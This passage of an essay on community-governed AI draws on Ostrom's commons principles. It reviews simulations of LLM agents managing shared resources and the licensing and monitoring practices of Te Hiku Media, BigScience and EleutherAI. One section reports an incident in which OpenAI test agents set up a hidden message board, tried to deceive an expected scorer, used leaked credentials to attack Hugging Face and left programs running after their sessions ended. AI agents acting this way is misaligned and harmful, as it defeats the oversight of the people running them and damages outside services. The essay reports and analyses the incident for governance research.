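| Declines until it can barely feed five | Laws by majority vote | 2 |
| Declines until it can feed only four | No laws | 0 |
| Declines until it can feed only four | Laws by majority vote | 1 |
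| Declines until it can feed only four | One agent can enact laws alone | 6 |
| Declines until it can feed only four | Majority vote, with more reasoning before decisions | 11 |
| Declines until it can feed only four | Majority vote, with a reserve of 100 fish | 11 |

Self-government hardly helped when fish were scarce. It seems to have helped when they were plentiful, but that result was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. The reserve worked because it gave the agents saved fish to share out, and they rarely tried to expel anyone. All five members stayed in ten of the eleven successes with the reserve, whereas every success with extra reasoning involved expelling someone.

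The agents' votes also depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm put one law that would expel a member to a vote many times. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named a member who would be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. The difference remained when voters were shown the full program, even though most of them described the expulsion correctly. Communities that let agents negotiate for them would need to watch who writes the ballot.

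In both experiments, the agents belonged to one small group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that work for different users, which is closer to a world of community-run models. The researchers had three models write strategies that favoured either the group or the user, and turn them into code. They then simulated 512 users who could see how well other people's assistants were doing and switch to a more successful kind.

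In one simulated game, each assistant has a coin that it can keep or put into a pot. The pot doubles, and everyone gets an equal share. If all contribute, each ends up with two coins, and if nobody does, each has one. A contributor gets back half of its own coin in a group of four, but only about three hundredths of it in a group of 64. Selfish assistants, which keep their coins, therefore do better than their neighbours, and the gain from keeping a coin grows with the group. Users in the simulation copied whoever was doing best, so larger groups moved towards mostly selfish assistants and poor results for everyone.

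Something similar can happen outside a simulation. Willis and colleagues point out that competing programs collecting AI training data have overwhelmed some small code-hosting websites, although presumably none of the programs' owners wanted the sites to go down.

But the assistants in this experiment were anonymous and could not talk to one another, and Ostrom's human subjects also overharvested under those conditions. The experiment suggests that connecting many communities' agents without shared institutions is risky, but it doesn't show that such institutions would fail. The case for local models under central limits depends on nested institutions, which none of these three studies tested.

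### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in these simulations mostly failed because they cooperated too little, but OpenAI's agents did real damage in July 2026 by cooperating so readily.

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be beaten this way, which they didn't intend. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in environments that should have isolated them from each other. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, where any agent could create a folder whose name the others could read.

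On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used a folder name to ask for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the folders as a message board. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The fullest independent account of what followed the request is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR with the research group Redwood Research.

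The agents found a way to calculate the flag for any task within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI was not running that check.

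This search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day, the same agent discovered that a specially prepared dataset could make the site's servers return unrelated files, and others went on to run their own code there. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 per cent of those that had been active on the board for some hours. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

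The agents on the board soon developed roles and rules. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Shared files and tools had owners, and other agents could call for a hold or a veto. When one owner stopped responding, a second agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over the job. The owner later thanked it. The veto process worked less well when an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead because none had arrived. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

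Ostrom would have recognised much of this, because the users made their own rules, adapted them to local conditions and had ways to deal with conflicts. But Hugging Face had no seat on the board and no veto. Rules that help a group manage its own affairs can also help it harm outsiders, as in a cartel.

The board also met one of Tomašev and colleagues' tests for recognising a patchwork, because it achieved things that its members could not have achieved alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scorer behaves. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets left behind small programs to report to the board after the agents stopped, even though a malfunction in these programs could have made the agents fail their own tasks. However, these agents were near copies of one another, unlike the complementary specialists in the financial report, and their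 strength came from numbers and shared information.

OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from its agents crashed the software store. The company investigated, paused some of its tests and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages earlier agents had left there. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July for reasons that METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

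METR's account has important limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential material from their report, although METR found that OpenAI had made no important removals without disclosing them. The three investigators had six days at the company and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of this material. They warn that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, so the account may be too favourable to the agents or may exaggerate how well they were organised.

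### Would separate owners have prevented it?

One company ran every agent on the board. About 95 per cent were copies of a single model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. So the incident is good evidence that many agents can fail together, but it doesn't show that dispersed ownership makes this more likely.

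Concentration probably made it easier for the agents to work together. They were trying to beat the same test, could leave messages in the same store, and in most cases ran on the same model. METR noticed that they often understood very cryptic messages immediately, and suggests that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents in a thousand towns that ran different models on their own computers would have lacked most of these advantages. They would also have had less reason to work together, since a fishing cooperative's model and a clinic's model have no common scorer to deceive.

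Agents with separate owners could still cooperate, though. Agents that can use the internet can find other places to leave messages, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Agents don't have to run on the same model to cooperate either, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked alongside copies of the prototype, although one company had made both. If many towns fine-tuned the same base model for agents that bought supplies or booked transport from one another, those agents would have some of the similarity that seems to have helped OpenAI's agents.

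An incident involving agents with many owners would be harder to stop and investigate. OpenAI could pause its own tests, withdraw the prototype and give investigators transcripts from more than a thousand agents. If a thousand towns had owned those agents, each town would have held only its own agent's transcripts, and a town that shut down its agent would have left the other 999 running. The towns would need compatible logs and an agreement about who could halt everyone's agents in an emergency. To avoid the single off switch that Civic AI warns about, they could let any of several independent bodies stop the agents but require more than one to agree before the agents started again.

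## How well existing community AI projects monitor and sanction

An agreement about who may stop a harmful AI system only helps if somebody notices the harm and can act on it. The irrigators Ostrom studied had guards, fines and a court to do this. The few communities that already build or run AI models have far fewer of these institutions.

### A map of AI held in common

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) sorts community AI projects by what people share and how they govern it. They may share data, computing power, models, knowledge (such as tests and documentation) or energy. Garrido-Merchán pairs each of these five resources with each of Ostrom's eight principles and rates how developed existing institutions are for each of the 40 combinations, on a four-point scale.

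Institutions for sharing data score best overall, because data trusts, cooperatives and Indigenous groups were working on them before today's large models existed. Graduated sanctions are among the least developed functions. For example, hospitals can train a model together without sharing patients' records if each trains it on its own records and sends only the resulting adjustments to a coordinator. If one hospital sends corrupted adjustments, the others can usually do nothing except expel it, even for a first offence.

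The ratings, which Garrido-Merchán calls "a map, not a measurement", are one researcher's judgements from published work and don't show whether any project prevented harm. AI projects get strong ratings for monitoring models, but this mostly means that they publish information about a model's training data, behaviour and energy use. That information helps people judge the model but doesn't show what users are doing with it.

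### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in New Zealand's far north, builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It belongs to five tribes, whose trustees represent them. Its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes a meeting in May 2013 where elders and other native speakers confirmed its purpose of passing on the language as people speak it in the region. Membership is therefore clear, although 84 per cent of the tribes' members live outside the region.

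The tribes' trust has helped Te Hiku collect training data. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) reports that about 2,500 people gave Te Hiku 310 hours of recordings within ten days. Te Hiku later expanded its training data to about 5,000 hours, and the share of words its model got wrong fell from 27 to 10 per cent.

Te Hiku's language specialists can also stop a model from going into use, and have done so. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version that made fewer mistakes overall and handled changes of speaker better. But the specialists noticed that it no longer reliably understood the many northern speakers who pronounce "wh" as "h". For example, it turned *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua*.

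The specialists refused to release a model that misrecognized the dialect of its intended users. It also confused two common words, *ko* and *kua*, but they didn't consider this serious enough to delay the release because the sentences were still grammatical. The engineers suspected that adding 930 hours of English had caused the dialect problem. They fixed it with about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages.

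Leoni and colleagues work for Te Hiku, so their account is sympathetic to it. Still, it is good evidence for Tang and Green's claim that communities notice faults that outsiders miss, because a company that looked only at the overall error rate would have released the model.

Te Hiku's arrangements for dealing with misuse by others are less developed. Outside developers can use its tools through an API, which lets their software send recordings to Te Hiku's system and get text back. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), they must first sign a binding agreement that forbids them to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data or to build their own collections of Māori language.

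Some of these violations would be easier to see than others. Somebody building a collection would probably send an unusual number of recordings, but a secretly recorded conversation could look just like an interview. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* also leaves guardianship of the recordings with whoever submitted them. That protects users' privacy, but it may make it awkward for Te Hiku to search them for misuse.

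The licence grants access only to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Neither it nor Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku's transcription tool, sets out a scale of penalties for breaking its terms. Te Hiku could presumably warn a user before withdrawing access, but neither licence requires it to.

New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights, so Te Hiku depends heavily on these agreements, which bind only the people who sign them. Anyone Te Hiku turns away can try Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recognition model, which also handles Māori. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to its critique of Whisper as "another case study in Colonisation".

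Other institutions monitor Te Hiku itself to some extent. In 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ agreed to let it train its tools on old broadcasts held by the national audiovisual archive. The conditions, listed in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), forbid anyone from making money from access to the recordings or reusing them for other purposes, and require a review of how well the tools handle dialects. This arrangement resembles Ostrom's nested institutions, although the review covers accuracy rather than safety.

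### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was a much larger community but lasted a much shorter time. From May 2021 to July 2022, volunteers from around the world built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered. France provided time on a public supercomputer. Working groups covered topics such as data governance, bias and environmental impact, under an ethical charter that the participants had written together.

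Participants also discussed how to release the model responsibly. Their discussions led to a licence, dated 19 May 2022, that lets anyone use and alter BLOOM but prohibits certain uses, such as harassment. BigScience's (2022) *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* requires anyone who shares the model, or a version adapted from it, to pass on the same restrictions.

Enforcement was the weak point. The licence claims a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but BigScience could not do this to a copy on somebody else's computer. BigCode, a follow-on project, explained in *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* that its models also had no built-in mechanism for restricting them, although someone who hosted one could revoke a user's access key.

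The remaining option is to enforce the licence in court. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, considers a case where another company improves a BigScience model and somebody uses the improved version to harass people online. She asks whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or only the company could, and whether BigScience could sue the company if it did nothing. BLOOM's licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group of volunteers whose workshop ended two months later. They seem unlikely to agree to bring a case.

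*BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which explains a later version of the licence, argues that restrictions deter people even when nobody is enforcing them, because somebody always might. That is plausible for a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect, but much less so for an anonymous harasser.

Even legitimate developers often fail to pass on a model's licence restrictions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Users of those applications may never have learned that some uses were forbidden, though this doesn't mean that a third of the applications caused harm.

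The workshop's members kept collaborating after it ended, but less intensely, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023). The workshop's licence had a longer influence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that licences with similar use restrictions covered 12.1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face by 2025. New tools are still needed to track whether users follow those restrictions.

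Garrido-Merchán considers projects more durable when they share several resources rather than one, and uses BLOOM as a leading example of a project that shares several. The model still exists, but the community that governed it lasted little more than a year, whereas the youngest of the successful institutions Ostrom studied was over a century old.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI shows that a community can build a language model with little formal structure. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. *Governing the Ungovernable* (Luis Lozano Paredes, The Reflexive Machine, 2025) describes it as a group with no formal membership or constitution, held together by norms and a shared purpose. It has since set up a non-profit institute and was still releasing models in 2025.

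Lozano Paredes argues that working in public is itself a form of governance, because anyone can spot errors and raise concerns. This is a good way to find faults in a model or its training data, but it reveals little about how people use the model privately.

One case of misuse came to light because a criminal advertised it. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails. It apparently ran on GPT-J, a model that EleutherAI had published two years earlier under a licence with no restrictions on use. EleutherAI had no way to sanction the seller, who held no account with it and had broken none of its rules. The seller shut WormGPT down a few weeks later, after press attention.

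EleutherAI can still decide what a model learns before publishing its weights. It helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, a study by O'Brien and colleagues that filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. For a community that gives its models away, such precautions matter more than rules for users because they keep working, at least for a while, after the community loses control of the copies.

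Prime Intellect, another project in Lozano Paredes's essay, has more elaborate monitoring. It trains models on computers that people contribute from around the world, uses software to verify their work and gives people votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. But verifying that contributors did the computing honestly doesn't show how people will use the finished model. Garrido-Merchán also warns that token-based voting can let the richest members take over.

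### The projects against Ostrom's principles

The table compares Te Hiku's hosted tools with the other two projects' published models. The entries are rough judgements from the evidence above, and a project may have informal arrangements it hasn't described publicly.

| Principle | Te Hiku Media | BigScience's BLOOM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Yes: five tribes, and approved outside users | For builders, but anyone can download the model | No formal membership, and anyone can download the models |
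| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes, based on Māori custom | One licence for the whole world | Permissive licences for the whole world |
| Users help change the rules | Partly, through elders, trustees and staff | Participants did, while later users could only comment | Contributors can, informally |
| Accountable monitors | Yes for accuracy, unclear for misuse | None for private use | None for private use |
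| Graduated penalties | None published | None, apart from possible legal action | None for users of the models |
| Cheap settlement of disputes | None published for outside users | None for users since the workshop ended | Public discussion, which users can ignore |
| Outside recognition | State funding, but no law on Māori data sovereignty | Ordinary copyright and contract law | A legally recognised non-profit |
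| Nested institutions | Tribes and a national network of tribal radio stations | Working groups, until 2022 | Loose ties with other research groups |

Of the three projects, Te Hiku comes closest to meeting Ostrom's principles, and it is the only one that keeps outside users on a system it controls. The two are probably related, because several of the principles require a community to know who is using its resource.

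### Hosting a model or giving it away

A community that hosts its own model can respond to misuse in stages. Suppose a company uses a tribe's speech model to build its own collection of recordings. The tribe could ask for an explanation, then limit how many recordings the company may send each day, then suspend its access for a month, and finally end the agreement. The early steps would serve the same purpose as the small first fines in Castellón.

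A community that has published the weights can't take any of these steps, because it doesn't control the copies. Its main sanction is legal action, which is possible only if it can identify the user, afford a lawyer and show that the licence forbids what the user did. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) warns copyright owners that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". It recommends that they also use contracts or controlled access, which is roughly what Te Hiku does.

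Penalties that start small are better suited to people who copy recordings than to people who seek help with a weapon. If somebody asks a hosted model how to spread a virus, a warning would be far too weak. The host should refuse at once and cut off access, which it can do only if it checks requests as they arrive. A host that reads its logs once a month may not learn about the request until after the model has answered it.

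Hosting also makes users depend on the host. If Te Hiku ran out of money or a hostile group took over its board, outside users could lose the tools or find that the rules had changed. BLOOM's users, by contrast, can keep running the model long after the workshop's end. A community that publishes its model frees users from this dependence but gives up the ability to stop misuse. The main danger in publishing a Māori speech model is exploitation of the language. The case for hosting is much stronger when a model could help with a pathogen.

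### Who pays for the watching?

A one-time grant can pay for building a model, but monitoring its use costs money every year. In the field experiments on forests and water, organisers had to train and pay the monitors.

Te Hiku has had more stable support than most community AI projects. According to *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), a Māori treaty claim over radio frequencies funded its speech recognition research, and Te Hiku bought its computer chips at half price. In 2020 it also began receiving seven years of state science funding. Even so, its data science project had only 11 people in 2024. Two or three language specialists and three or four engineers from that group reviewed each new model, and they could hardly have read every user's requests as well.

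Other projects depend on donations. *Māori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that its developers chose not to release publicly. The researcher Te Taka Keegan wants three tribes, rather than his university, to become its guardians, and has been discussing this with them. A company in Wellington donated a year of web hosting and computing. After that year, the tribes might be unable to run the voice, even if they have the right to decide how people use it.

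BigScience avoided some of these continuing costs by giving BLOOM away. A French public body had granted the computing for training, and each user had to find a computer large enough to run the model. This made the release affordable but left no shared service where anyone could watch for misuse. Kostakis and Tympas want public money to go directly to communities that maintain tools people use, because even popular open-source AI projects struggle to find lasting support. Stanger's plan for libraries, at roughly $10 million for each of the first institutions, is at least large enough to include such work.

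Te Hiku's specialists could recognise a mangled northern verb because they knew the dialect. Judging whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen requires very different expertise. Even with more money, a small community would have little reason to employ a virologist, so it would probably have to rely on a shared testing laboratory.

### No evidence yet on safety

No published evaluation appears to have tested whether any of these projects' rules or monitoring reduced misuse or the risk of catastrophe. Te Hiku has measured accuracy, and BigScience studied bias and its model's carbon emissions. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest, but it tested how well filtered models resist retraining, not how well a community governs its users.

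A basic test of a hosted model wouldn't be very expensive. With the community's permission, researchers could open 50 accounts and use half of them to break its rules in harmless ways. They could then record how many violations the community noticed, how long it took, how it responded, and how many innocent users it accused. The results would show whether anyone was monitoring the model's use, but not the risk of a catastrophe.

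All three projects achieved much of what they intended, so the lack of such evidence does not make them failures. Te Hiku set out to keep a language alive, and a speech recognition model would not help anyone make a virus. OECD's *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0* explains that BigScience wanted people everywhere to have free access to a large language model. Tight control would have defeated that purpose. EleutherAI wanted to let researchers study models that companies kept private.

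Existing community AI projects were set up for other purposes, so they provide only limited evidence about a plan to make AI safer. Te Hiku restricts access mainly because it fears that richer outsiders would profit from its people's language. That concern led it to approve users, require signed agreements and keep control of its own service. A community with a more dangerous model would need all of these safeguards, along with people who could recognise dangerous requests and the authority to act on them immediately.
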